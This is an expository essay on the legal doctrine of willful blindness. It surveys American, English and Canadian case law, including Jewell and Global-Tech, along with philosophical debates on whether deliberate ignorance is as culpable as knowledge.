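The majority argued that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable. They added that in ordinary speech people "know" things they are less than certain of, so a person can act knowingly if he is aware that a fact is highly probable. They also worried that if only positive knowledge counted, drug traffickers would exploit deliberate ignorance as a defence. Many couriers could truthfully testify that they did not know what they were carrying, and a jury that believed them would have to acquit.

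Jewell is an odd example of refusing to look, because he searched most of the car and stopped only at the place where he was likely to learn something.

### Knowledge as a high probability

The majority in Jewell relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability" that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The drafters wrote in their commentary that the section deals with what British writers called wilful blindness, and later courts have often treated it as the Code's version of the doctrine.

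Simons calls this highly misleading, because the definition contains nothing about avoidance. Suppose the landlord with the old boiler is 90% sure that it leaks, and no engineer can come before the tenant moves in. He hasn't avoided finding out, but under the Code he counts as knowing. If he thinks there is a 30% chance of a leak and turns down a free inspection so that he can deny everything later, he doesn't count as knowing. He may well be reckless, since recklessness requires awareness of only a substantial risk.

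The Code does not say how high a "high probability" must be, and neither do most courts. Simons is nearly certain that the drafters meant more than 50%, because they described an Ohio law as broader than their own, and that law required only that a fact be "probable". Wilson quotes an early draft that used "substantial probability" instead. The final wording keeps knowledge further apart from recklessness than the draft did.

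Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on the Ninth Circuit and later a Supreme Court justice, dissented in Jewell with three colleagues. He accepted the Code's definition but thought the jury instruction departed from it in three ways. First, it did not require Jewell to be aware of a high probability that the car held drugs. Kennedy gave the example of a child on holiday in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may choose to take it home without learning what is inside, yet he is entirely innocent. Second, the instruction did not tell jurors to acquit if Jewell actually believed there were no drugs. Third, it allowed them to convict him even if they found he was ignorant, although the Code's definition required them to find that he knew.

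### The copied fryer

The current federal test comes from a dispute about a deep fryer. SEB, a French appliance maker, had an American patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer did not find SEB's patent and reported that the design infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha began selling the fryers to Sunbeam, and Sunbeam undercut SEB in the American market.

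SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other sellers to infringe SEB's patent. In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), named after Pentalpha's parent company, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company is liable for inducing infringement only if it knows that the acts it induces infringe a patent. Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when it heard that SEB had sued Sunbeam.

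The lower appeals court had ruled that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent, and that doing so was a form of actual knowledge. Eight of the nine justices rejected that test but still ruled against Pentalpha. Justice Alito wrote that a willfully blind defendant must:

1. believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists, and
2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

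The lower court's test did not satisfy the first element, because a "known risk" may be quite small, or the second, because a company can be deliberately indifferent to a risk without trying to avoid the facts. If the Court had accepted deliberate indifference, a manufacturer that knew patents were common in its industry and didn't bother to search for them might have counted as knowing about one it had never heard of. The majority wanted to keep willful blindness separate from recklessness and to reserve it for defendants who could almost be said to have known.

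The justices thought Pentalpha had been willfully blind. It had researched the market and knew how well SEB's fryer was selling. Its chief executive, John Sham, was an inventor on many American patents and knew that products for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings. He could not explain why he had not told the lawyer that Pentalpha had copied SEB's fryer, and the justices could think of no motive except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability". Keeping quiet is hardly an action, but Sham had also paid for a legal opinion while withholding the fact that would have made it useful.

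Read literally, this test is harder to satisfy than the Model Penal Code's, which requires only awareness of the high probability. It therefore expands the law only where "knowledge" would otherwise mean near certainty, or where a defendant insists he believed the fact was false.

### May a court stretch the word "knowing"?

Kennedy, who had dissented in Jewell 35 years earlier, was the only dissenter in the Supreme Court. He wrote that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not broaden a law by analogy. Even if avoiding a fact were as bad as knowing it, he argued, that would be a reason for Congress to change the statute. He also doubted that the two are always equally bad, since a defence lawyer who avoids learning that his client is lying may be less culpable than one who knowingly presents perjury. He saw no reason to bring a theory of blame into patent law, whose constitutional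 purpose is to promote progress.

The justices also disagreed about precedent. In Spurr v. United States (1899), the Court said that a bank officer who certified a cheque the customer's account could not cover acted willfully if he purposely kept himself ignorant of whether the customer had the money. Alito read this as support for something like willful blindness. Kennedy replied that the earlier justices had only allowed a jury to infer a bad intention from the officer's conduct, and had never let blindness replace knowledge.

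Kennedy thought the doctrine unnecessary anyway. Juries can't see into a defendant's mind, so they always infer knowledge from circumstances, which can include attempts to avoid evidence. He thought a jury might well find that Pentalpha had actually known. But this jury had never heard the new test, so he would have sent the case back instead of deciding on the jury's behalf.

Judge Graber had made a more detailed argument from the wording of statutes in her dissent to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007). The federal drug law Heredia was charged under covers people who act "knowingly or intentionally". Elsewhere in the same law, Congress punished people who know "or have reasonable cause to believe" something. Graber concluded that Congress knew how to reach people who lack knowledge and had not done so here. The majority replied that "reasonable cause" is a lower standard,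 based on what a reasonable person would think, and that its use elsewhere has no bearing on how to define knowledge. They also noted that Congress had amended the law many times since *Jewell* without objecting to that decision.

Graber's argument about the text is stronger than the argument from congressional silence, since Congress leaves laws alone for many reasons. But her objection matters less if "knowing" already includes near certainty, as both she and the Jewell majority believed. She gives the example of a wife whose husband stays out until one in the morning every Thursday and comes home with lipstick on his shirt. Friends would agree that the wife knows about the affair, even if she has never tried to confirm it.

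### Is failing to ask enough?

Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer was clear evidence of avoidance, but it is much harder to tell whether someone who just asked no questions was avoiding the answer.

In United States v. Giovannetti (1990), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, ruled that a trial judge should not have given an "ostrich instruction". This instruction tells jurors that they may find that a defendant knew something if he buried his head in the sand. Nicholas Janis had rented a house to gamblers, and prosecutors accused him of helping their illegal business. He may or may not have known what his tenants were doing, but nobody had shown that he avoided finding out. He had not, for example, changed his daily commute to avoid driving past the house, according to LexPlug's summary of the decision, *United States v. Guy Giovannetti and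 Nicholas Janis*.

Later Seventh Circuit judges accepted that avoidance can be purely psychological. Simons quotes a 2006 decision that distinguishes physical acts of avoidance from a mental effort to cut off one's curiosity. The judges admitted that nobody can directly observe whether a defendant made this effort or simply lacked curiosity. In 2015 the same court was sceptical of the idea in the case of a man whom smugglers had paid to take money into Mexico. He had never asked where the money came from, but he had no need to know, so his failure to ask did not show that he was avoiding the answer. The court allowed, however, that failing to ask can be unnatural enough to count as evasion.

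The Ninth Circuit has been more willing to treat a failure to ask as deliberate ignorance. In an unpublished ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2016) considered the case of a man whom strangers had paid $200 to unload unidentified cargo from a boat. He rode for hours in a van to a deserted beach at midnight, and a witness said that people in the van had discussed the logistics of unloading marijuana. The judges held that a jury could reasonably treat his failure to ask as deliberate ignorance, although it could just as reasonably have decided that he knew.

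The facts of Heredia's case were less clear. She was driving her mother, an aunt and two children from Nogales to Tucson in another aunt's car when border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk. She admitted suspecting drugs, because her mother was nervous and carrying a lot of cash despite having no job. But she said she had grown suspicious only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to stop. The jurors could have disbelieved that, because she had noticed a strong smell of detergent before leaving and had not believed the car owner's explanation for it.

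Heredia argued that a defendant should count as willfully blind only if she stayed ignorant in order to have a defence. The majority disagreed, because they thought the requirement of deliberate avoidance already protected people who had no safe or practical way to find out. Such people had not really chosen ignorance.

Judge Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result, thought this put too many innocent people at risk of conviction. He pointed to FedEx, which doesn't open every package although it surely carries drugs sometimes, and to a son who suspects that his mother, "a child of the sixties", has marijuana in her suitcase. FedEx wants to save time and avoid offending customers, and the son doesn't want to search his mother's clothes, so neither is trying to evade the law. The high-probability element already protects FedEx, which has no reason to suspect any particular package. It does not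 protect the son if he is fairly sure about the suitcase, so his case better supports considering motive. Simons reports that the First and Eleventh Circuits seem to require a motive of avoiding liability.

Global-Tech did not settle these disagreements. The Supreme Court referred to "deliberate actions" and "active efforts", which suggests that doing nothing is not enough. But the Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, still requires only that the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth". The government still need not prove that the defendant's motive was to have a defence.

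### The risk of convicting people for carelessness

A juror who hears that ignorance can count as knowledge may start asking whether the defendant should have checked. That is the test for negligence, and jurors who applied it would convict many people whom Congress excluded by writing "knowingly". In Jewell, Kennedy worried that jurors would convict because a reasonable man would have inspected the car.

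Some older wording made it easier to treat indifference as knowledge. In 1997 the Seventh Circuit said that jurors could sometimes infer knowledge from strong suspicion combined with "active indifference to the truth". The Supreme Court later found indifference insufficient. Under the Ninth Circuit's current instruction, which is more careful, jurors may not find knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish", or if he actually believed that the fact was false.

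The majority in Heredia saw little danger, because courts presume that juries follow their instructions. That presumption is convenient for appeals, but it isn't evidence of how jurors behave. A guilty verdict also usually doesn't reveal the jurors' reasons. In Heredia's trial, jurors could have convicted her because they thought she had helped load the drugs, or because they believed she knew nothing and blamed her for not looking. Simons thinks the doctrine is justifiable in principle, but that courts should narrow it sharply or, preferably, suspend it until research shows that people can apply it accurately and consistently.

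### England and Canada

English lawyers also speak of "blind-eye knowledge", a phrase that Trusts and Estates' *Accessory liability and blind eye knowledge* connects with Nelson's telescope.

The English test depends on what the defendant himself suspected. In a case published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), magistrates had found that a man "ought to have known" that a kettle was stolen. The appeal judges held that he had to know or believe it was stolen, or suspect it and deliberately shut his eyes. It was not enough that any reasonable man would have realised it. In *Regina v Griffiths* (1974), the Court of Appeal approved telling jurors that they may infer knowledge or belief if the defendant deliberately shut his eyes. This comes close to Kennedy's view that avoidance is evidence of knowledge, not a substitute for it.

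In The Star Sea (2001), a dispute over a shipowner's insurance, the House of Lords held that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge only when someone has a well-grounded suspicion about specific facts and decides not to confirm it. A general feeling that something might be wrong with a ship is not enough.

Canadian judges put more weight on the failure to inquire. Wilson describes a 1956 Ontario case in which a man named Marabella asked where some suspiciously cheap copper had come from. The seller told him never to mind and said he could take the copper to Hamilton if Marabella didn't want it. Marabella bought it without asking anything more. The judge convicted him of possessing stolen goods because he had stopped asking questions in order to avoid a dangerous answer.

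The Supreme Court of Canada stated the modern rule in Sansregret v. The Queen (1985). A person is willfully blind if he realizes he needs to inquire but chooses not to because he does not want to know the truth. Sansregret broke into his former girlfriend's home and threatened her. Fearing for her life, she pretended to reconcile with him and submitted to sex. He knew that she had complained of rape after a similar attack weeks earlier. The trial judge acquitted him of rape because he found that Sansregret honestly believed she had consented. An appeal court convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction.

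Under the Model Penal Code, a person who actually believes a fact is false does not know it, so Sansregret's belief would have mattered more. The Canadian judges gave it no weight because he had reached it by deliberately ignoring what he had reason to check. Their approach stops people from avoiding guilt by deceiving themselves, but it also means the law treats a man as knowing something he sincerely believed to be false.

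In R. v. Briscoe (2010), the same court considered a man who had driven a group to a golf course, where some of them raped and murdered a 13-year-old girl. He had told one of them to do whatever they wanted, but not around him, because he did not want to see anything. The trial judge acquitted him for lack of knowledge. The Supreme Court agreed that he should face a new trial because the judge should have considered whether he strongly suspected the plan and chose not to hear about it. The justices stressed that willful blindness requires a person to suppress a suspicion, which is more than failing to ask.

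### Four couriers

To see how the American tests apply, suppose a man accepts $500 to drive a locked suitcase across a border. The suitcase contains heroin, and he commits the offence only if he knows he is carrying drugs.

| What the courier thinks and does | Model Penal Code | Global-Tech | Ninth Circuit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects nothing | Does not know | Not willfully blind | No knowledge |
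| Thinks there is a 20% chance of drugs and asks nothing | Does not know | Not willfully blind | No knowledge |
| Is 95% sure and drives off without asking | Knows | Probably not willfully blind | Depends on whether his silence was deliberate avoidance |
| Is 95% sure and refuses the sender's offer to open the case | Knows | Willfully blind | Knowledge |

The courier who suspects nothing is not guilty of this offence, even if being paid $500 for an easy drive would have made anyone else suspicious. He may be negligent, but negligence is not enough. The courier who suspects a little may be reckless. Even if he turned down an offer to look inside, he would not count as knowing under the American tests, because 20% is not a high probability. A Canadian prosecutor would have a better chance under Sansregret if the courier realised he ought to check and declined because he did not want the answer.

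Courts disagree most about a defendant who is nearly sure of a fact and does nothing to check it. Under the Model Penal Code, his confidence is enough to count as knowledge, whether or not he could have checked. Global-Tech also requires deliberate action to avoid learning the truth, which he has probably not taken. A jury can still find, without any special doctrine, that someone who is 95% sure of a fact knows it.

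The courier who refuses to look is willfully blind under Global-Tech, but his reason could still matter. He has the motive that Kleinfeld wanted the jury to find if he refused so that he could tell customs officers he didn't know what he was carrying, but not if he refused because he thought the sender would shoot anyone who saw the contents. In the Ninth Circuit, he could argue that his fear of being shot left him no real choice.

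### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so courts have to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. American federal courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their jobs. This is simple if one employee knows everything that matters, as Sham did at Pentalpha, but harder if each employee knows only a part.

A court can treat a company as knowing everything its employees know between them, even if no single employee knows all of it. The best-known example is United States v. Bank of New England (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jurors that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest,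 the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

Other judges have been wary of adding up what different employees know. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected this approach in a fraud case against the contractor SAIC, because it would let a plaintiff prove guilty knowledge by combining facts that were innocent on their own. The approach is also a poor way to establish willful blindness, which requires someone who suspects the truth and avoids learning it. If three clerks each know one harmless fact, none of them has done that, but a manager who keeps them apart so that nobody puts the facts together may have, and the case then depends on the manager's state of mind.

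English courts have traditionally held that a company has guilty knowledge only if one of the few people who direct it does. In 1971 Tesco escaped liability for a misleading price because the store manager at fault was not one of those people. This rule favours large companies, whose directors are furthest from daily operations. In 2023 Parliament also made companies liable when their senior managers commit fraud, bribery or other economic crimes.

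### Two recent Supreme Court rulings

Congress can avoid the argument over the word "knowing" by defining it. Under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the federal government, a person acts knowingly if he has actual knowledge, is deliberately ignorant of the truth or recklessly disregards it. In United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu (2023), whistleblowers accused two pharmacy chains of charging government health programmes more than their "usual and customary" prices by leaving out discounts many customers received. The lower courts had ruled for the chains because their reading of that phrase was objectively reasonable, regardless of what the chains actually believed.

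The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling and sent the case back. It held that liability depends on what the companies believed when they submitted the claims, so a reasonable interpretation that a lawyer devises afterwards does not protect a company that believed its claims were false. The justices described deliberate ignorance as being aware of a "substantial risk" that a claim is false and intentionally avoiding confirmation, which is a lower standard than the high probability required in Global-Tech.

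Knowledge has mattered much less in copyright cases since Cox v. Sony (2026). Music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices of infringement by its customers. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the companies argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees but cut off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

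The Supreme Court reversed the ruling that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that a provider is not liable just because it knows about infringement and continues the service. It must have intended the infringement, which means it either encouraged it or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote separately. According to *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (AIPLA, 2026), Sotomayor would have left room for other forms of liability. AIPLA, an association of intellectual-property lawyers, had argued for a similar position.

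Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the Supreme Court's ruling as upending decades of lower-court decisions that based liability on knowledge. Global-Tech still governs patents, where inducement has its own statute. But an internet provider that only supplies a connection now has little reason to avoid reading copyright notices, because knowing their contents no longer makes it a contributory infringer.

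## Is someone who avoids knowing as blameworthy as someone who knows?

Judges who treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge usually argue that a willfully ignorant wrongdoer is as blameworthy as one who knows, a claim called the equal culpability thesis. In experiments, however, people usually put more blame on the person who knew.

Sarch (2019), in *Criminally Ignorant*, states the thesis most precisely. His opening example is a chief executive who suspects, correctly, that managers at his car company are faking emissions tests. When advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters instead, never to mention the matter to him again, and not to discuss it with any engineer who might know. Sarch compares him with a chief executive who is otherwise identical and does the same things, but knows about the fraud. The thesis is true if the first executive is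 at least as culpable as the second.

The comparison has to be this close because people who commit the same crime can differ greatly in how blameworthy they are. Sarch imagines a secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with what she knows is a fraud. She is guilty but not very culpable, and an accountant who was slightly careless about a client's fraud might easily be just as culpable. If it were enough to be as culpable as the least blameworthy guilty person, the accountant's carelessness could substitute for knowledge.

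A court that relies on the thesis reasons roughly like this:

1. Some crimes require the defendant to have known an incriminating fact.
2. A willfully ignorant defendant did not know it.
3. He is nevertheless as culpable as someone who did the same thing knowingly.
4. A court may convict equally culpable people of the same crime.
5. A court may therefore convict the willfully ignorant defendant of a crime that requires knowledge.

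Premise 1 only reports what statutes say, but critics have challenged the other three.

### Does he really not know?

Some defendants who refuse to look already know what they would find. Philosophers traditionally define knowledge as a true belief justified by good enough evidence. Husak and Callender point out that whatever makes a courier avoid opening a suitcase is often strong evidence of what is inside. If he has overheard the sender talking about heroin, finding a bag of white powder would only confirm what he knows, and a chemical test would be better evidence still. A court can convict him for what he knows, without deciding whether ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge.

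Other willfully ignorant people lack knowledge on any definition. Husak and Callender imagine a stranger who offers either of two tourists $100 to carry a suitcase home but won't say what is in it. Both decline. He then offers each of them $100 to carry one of two suitcases, promising that one is empty, and they accept. With a third tourist and a second empty suitcase, each would think his own was probably empty. Husak and Callender think the tourists are willfully ignorant in every version, because they have good reason to suspect drugs. But knowledge requires belief, and a tourist who thinks his suitcase is probably empty doesn't believe he is carrying drugs.

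Refusing a test also cannot improve the evidence a person already has. Suppose two people each find a diamond and have the same inconclusive evidence that it is real. One has no way to check, while the other has a ruby, knows that only a real diamond will scratch it, and decides not to try because he doesn't want to know. If one doesn't know that his diamond is real, neither does the other. Premise 2 is therefore true of many willfully ignorant people, though not all.

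### May a court convict people because they are equally bad?

Husak and Callender reject premise 4. Many theorists think that an attempted murderer whose victim survives by luck is as culpable as a murderer, but no court may convict him of murder, because nobody died. Husak and Callender argue that, similarly, a court may not convict a man of knowing possession just because he is as culpable as someone who knew. They compare convicting him on that basis with a Nazi law that let judges punish an act under whichever criminal law fitted it best.

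Sarch replies that legislatures can deal with this by writing willful ignorance into the statute. According to Greenberg's review of *Criminally Ignorant*, Sarch lets another wrong substitute for a missing mental state only if the defendant showed as much disregard for the same interests as someone with that mental state. Tax evasion, however bad, could therefore never substitute for knowing that a suitcase contained drugs.

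Child thinks that two wrongs can match in both respects and still differ in kind. Someone who avoids deciding whether to break the law does something different from someone who knowingly breaks it, and the law distinguishes between mental states partly to label offenders accurately. Sarch accepts this about purpose, since he doesn't think ignorance alone can ever count as acting on purpose, and Child asks why knowledge should be different.

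These objections limit what a court may do to the chief executive. They don't settle how much blame he deserves.

### Motives for not knowing

Apart from his refusal to find out, a willfully ignorant person is less culpable than someone who knows. Simons compares two people carrying identical packages of drugs, one almost certain that his package contains drugs and the other thinking there is a 20% chance. Other things being equal, the first is more culpable because he is willing to run a greater risk of committing the crime. For the second to be equally culpable, something about his refusal to look must make up the difference.

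A person's motive for avoiding knowledge might make him as blameworthy as someone who knows. Husak and Callender call a defendant willfully ignorant only if he stayed ignorant in order to have a defence if caught, not because he was lazy or incurious. This motive distinguishes him from people who are merely reckless, but Husak and Callender doubt that it always makes him as blameworthy as someone who knew. The only explicit argument they found that it does comes from Perkins and Boyce, who wrote that no honest person would avoid finding out for fear of learning that his plan was illegal. That is true, but it doesn't show that he is as blameworthy as someone who knew, because some dishonest people are worse than others.

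Husak and Callender also note that the typical willfully ignorant defendant is a courier, who plays a minor part in someone else's scheme. They cite a proposal by Paul Robinson to punish lesser participants half or two-thirds as severely as organisers. Playing a minor part is a good reason for leniency towards couriers, but it doesn't count against Sarch's version of the thesis, because that version compares a courier who suspects with one who knows, and both play the same part.

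Requiring a wish for a legal defence also excludes people who seem to belong. If the chief executive refused the investigation only because he wanted the money for his headquarters, he was not thinking about a defence. Wieland avoids this problem by holding that the two wrongdoers are equally blameworthy whenever their motives are equally bad. An executive who stays ignorant to protect his profits would then be as blameworthy as one who knows about the fraud and lets it continue for the same reason.

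Sarch objects that criminal law mostly ignores motives when deciding guilt. Webster (2021), in *How to theorise about the criminal law*, replies that motives affect sentences, which are as much a part of criminal law as verdicts. Outside the law, Sarch's objection has little force, because people consider motives whenever they blame each other.

### What he would have done if he had known

Luban divides the willfully ignorant by what they would have done if they had known the truth. The schemer is determined to go ahead anyway and arranges his ignorance as protection. The weak person avoids the truth because he would have stopped if he had learned it. Suppose a landlord refuses to have his flat's boiler inspected. He is a schemer if he would rent out the flat whatever the inspector found and refuses so that he can deny everything later. He is weak if he refuses because a bad report would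 lead him to replace the boiler.

The schemer might be as blameworthy as someone who knows. He would have acted the same way if he had known, so his ignorance doesn't count in his favour. Simons mentions this counterfactual test as one reason for treating willful blindness as knowledge.

The test has two drawbacks. The experiments suggest that observers are poor at guessing what an ignorant person would have done had they known. Using the test also means blaming people for something they never did. Two landlords who refuse the same inspection and let identical flats have acted alike, and differ only in how they would have reacted to a report that neither read. Webster notes that criminal law does not normally punish a willingness to offend unless the person acts on it.

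The weak person's excuse is also less convincing than it looks. He avoided the truth because he expected it to give him a reason to stop. If his conscience worked well enough to make him afraid of a report, he should also have realized that he ought to read it.

### What refusing to look reveals

The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe argues that we care about mental states because they help show how much weight a person gives his own interests compared with other people's. In a passage that Simons quotes, Yaffe concludes that failing to inquire sometimes shows as much disregard for others as knowingly committing the crime. His argument uses a model based on expected utility.

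Suppose a stranger offers a courier $500 to deliver a suitcase. If the suitcase contains drugs, delivering it will do $10,000 of harm to other people. The courier counts each dollar of harm to others as a loss of w dollars to himself.

If he knows about the drugs, he makes the delivery only if 10,000w is less than 500, so w must be below 0.05. If he thinks there is a 20% chance of drugs and cannot check, his average loss is 2,000w, and he makes the delivery if w is below 0.25. His recklessness therefore reveals much less about him than a knowing delivery would.

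Now suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance of finding drugs but can check for free. If w is above 0.05, he would turn down the job if he found them, and checking would be worth 0.2 × (10,000w − 500) to him, which is positive. So if he doesn't check, w cannot be above 0.05.

| The courier who makes the delivery | The most a dollar of harm to others can matter to him |
|---|---|
| Knows there are drugs | 5 cents |
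| Thinks there is a 20% chance and cannot check | 25 cents |
| Thinks there is a 20% chance and refuses a free check | 5 cents |
| Thinks there is a 20% chance and refuses a check that would cost him $50 | 7.5 cents |

On these assumptions, refusing to look when looking would be no burden counts against him as much as knowing would, however weak his suspicion is. The refusal is weaker evidence against him if looking would be a burden.

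The calculation assumes that the courier would follow his present values after looking, but, as in the self-signalling model, he might not. A courier might count a dollar of harm to others as only four cents and still be unable to deliver heroin once he had seen it. His refusal to look shows that he cares too little about other people, but a courier who knowingly delivers heroin does something this one would not have done. The calculation is therefore a good argument for blaming Luban's schemer as much as someone who knows, but a weaker argument for blaming the weak person as much.

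In *Ignorance Lost*, Sarch (2018) argues that Yaffe's proof fails in some realistic cases, and that Yaffe's account makes culpability depend on motives more than criminal law does. He also suspects that Yaffe relies on the "additive" view, which Sarch himself defends. On this view, the blame for refusing to look adds to the blame for what the person does next.

### A serious enough failure to find out

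Since 2014, Sarch has defended a restricted version of the thesis that willful ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. Sarch (2017) argues in *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine* that the unrestricted thesis covers too many cases and that the alternatives proposed by Husak, Luban and others don't fix this. In his version, willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge if it involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself" (from his 2019 book, as quoted by Webster).

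Sarch's account in *Criminally Ignorant* adds together two kinds of blame. A person who suspects a fact and acts anyway is already reckless. If he also had a duty to find out, and didn't do so without a good enough reason, he is to blame for that too. According to Ferzan's review of the book, Sarch treats the two together as equivalent to knowledge.

Suppose that knowingly carrying drugs deserves 10 units of blame, carrying them with a strong suspicion deserves 8, and carrying them with a weak suspicion deserves 3. A strongly suspicious courier who refuses to look is as blameworthy as a knowing courier if the refusal adds 2 units, but a weakly suspicious courier's refusal would have to add 7. A weak suspicion usually creates only a weak duty to check, so the weakly suspicious courier's refusal is likely to add less blame than the other's. On this account, unlike in the calculation above,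 someone with only a slight suspicion will rarely be as blameworthy as someone who knows.

The duty can also give way to other considerations. Simons reports two of Sarch's examples. In one, a landlord suspects that his tenant is making drugs, but investigating would endanger his family. In the other, a parent who has just repaired a relationship with an adult child decides not to ask about a suspicious package. Neither would be as culpable as someone who knew, but the unrestricted thesis implies that they would be.

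Child worries that the restricted version still covers too much. Someone who plans to do something reckless hardly ever has a good reason to go ahead without checking, so almost every reckless offender who could have checked will have breached the duty. In Child's example, an arsonist who doesn't know whether a building is empty might count as knowing that someone was inside unless he searched every room. Sarch could answer that many of these breaches are not serious enough, but a jury would then need to know how serious a breach must be.

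Child also finds it hard to separate the failure to look from the crime. A courier could open the suitcase at any point on his journey, so there is no single moment when he refuses to look. Sarch connects the failure to the crime by requiring that the person was already planning the crime when he failed to inquire. But Child notes that elsewhere in the book Sarch seems to require only that the person was contemplating it.

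### Changing the offence instead

Simons accepts that some willfully blind people are about as culpable as people who know. He compares them with people who kill without intending to but are convicted of murder because they showed extreme indifference to life. In both cases, the law treats recklessness combined with something worse like a graver mental state.

Simons's doubts are about how the doctrine works in court. In experiments he describes, ordinary people sorted cases by the Model Penal Code's mental states. They could reliably tell acting on purpose from acting knowingly, and recklessness from negligence, but not knowledge from recklessness, the two states between which willful blindness lies. Simons also worries about whom the doctrine is used against. Supporters often defend it as a way to reach executives who arrange to be able to deny knowledge, but prosecutors use it frequently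 in drug cases, where defendants are disproportionately Black and Latino.

Ira Robbins and others would drop the willful blindness doctrine and make recklessness enough for conviction. This would cover every willfully ignorant defendant, since all of them are at least reckless. Husak and Callender object that many other people would also risk prosecution, such as importers of legal goods from countries that produce drugs. These importers must have considered that someone might hide drugs in a shipment, so they would have to search everything to avoid that risk. Simons's partial answer is that the Model Penal Code counts people as reckless only if they depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave, which would protect an importer who takes normal precautions. He adds that a reckless offender should receive a lighter sentence than one who knew.

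A legislature could also divide a crime into grades, with a heavier penalty for knowledge, a lighter one for recklessness, and perhaps one in between for willful ignorance. This would match the idea that avoiding a fact is worse than taking a risk but not quite as bad as knowing. But jurors already struggle to distinguish knowledge from recklessness, and they would then have to distinguish willful ignorance from both.

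Husak and Callender prefer a separate, less serious offence of failing to make a reasonable inspection. It would apply to willfully ignorant people whether or not their suitcases contained drugs, because it would punish them for not looking. Jurors would still have to decide how much looking is reasonable. Jewell, the driver in the leading American case, searched the trunk of his car but not the secret compartment. But it is easier to decide what a driver should have searched than whether his state of mind was morally equivalent to knowledge.

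Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, would instead extend the law. He is concerned with lawyers, accountants and other professionals who have an incentive not to learn of their clients' fraud. They may never deliberately decide to stay ignorant, but recklessly allow their ignorance to continue. He argues that repeated recklessness of this kind can also be as bad as knowledge.

### Blame for what people do in ignorance

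If we add up the blame for two acts, we assume that a person's fault in becoming ignorant affects how much we should blame him for what he does afterwards. Philosophers disagree about this even when the person did not choose to be ignorant.

In a 1983 article, Holly Smith distinguished the "benighting act", which causes a person's ignorance, from the "unwitting act", the wrong that person later does because of it. The doctor who damages a premature baby's eyesight commits the benighting act when he neglects his medical journal, and the unwitting act when he treats the baby. He is clearly to blame for neglecting the journal, but less clearly for the treatment, since he was trying to save the baby and did what he thought best.

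Suppose another doctor neglects the same issue but never has to treat a premature baby. If people are blameworthy only for the benighting act, the two doctors are equally blameworthy, and the one who treated the baby was just unlucky. If people are also blameworthy for the unwitting act, the doctor who treated the baby is more blameworthy, although he had no more reason than the other to think he was doing harm. Many people take the second view of drunk drivers, blaming them for the deaths they cause as well as for drinking.

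The problem is milder for strategic ignorance. The doctor suspects nothing when he treats the baby, but the landlord who refused an inspection still suspects the boiler is unsafe when he hands over the keys. He is reckless at that moment, and we can blame him for that without appealing to his earlier refusal. We need the refusal only to justify the extra blame that is supposed to make him as blameworthy as someone who knew.

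Greenberg suggests asking why chosen ignorance should excuse anyone. Ignorance seems to excuse people only when it explains what they did. If you run over a neighbour's dog that is asleep under your car, you do so because you didn't know it was there. But if you were too drunk to notice the dog, your drunkenness explains the accident and your ignorance is no excuse. Greenberg says ignorance is also no excuse for a shopkeeper who buys suspiciously cheap trainers without asking where they came from, because he bought them to make a quick profit and stayed ignorant for the same reason.

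Greenberg's suggestion is simpler than adding up degrees of blame, and it fits the schemer well, but it fits the weak person less well. If the shopkeeper would have refused the trainers had he known they were stolen, his ignorance helps explain why he bought them. The suggestion would then partly excuse someone who avoided the truth because he knew it would stop him.

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, working separately, have used the link between ignorance and earlier fault to question a great deal of ordinary blame. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

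1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
2. He is to blame for being ignorant only if his ignorance came from an earlier act or omission for which he is to blame.
3. If he did not know that the earlier act or omission was wrong, the same questions arise about it.
4. Blame therefore has to go back, in the end, to something he did while knowing that it was wrong.

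Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident that someone deserves blame, because it is hard to tell whether they ever acted against their own better judgement. Zimmerman concludes that people are to blame much less often than we suppose.

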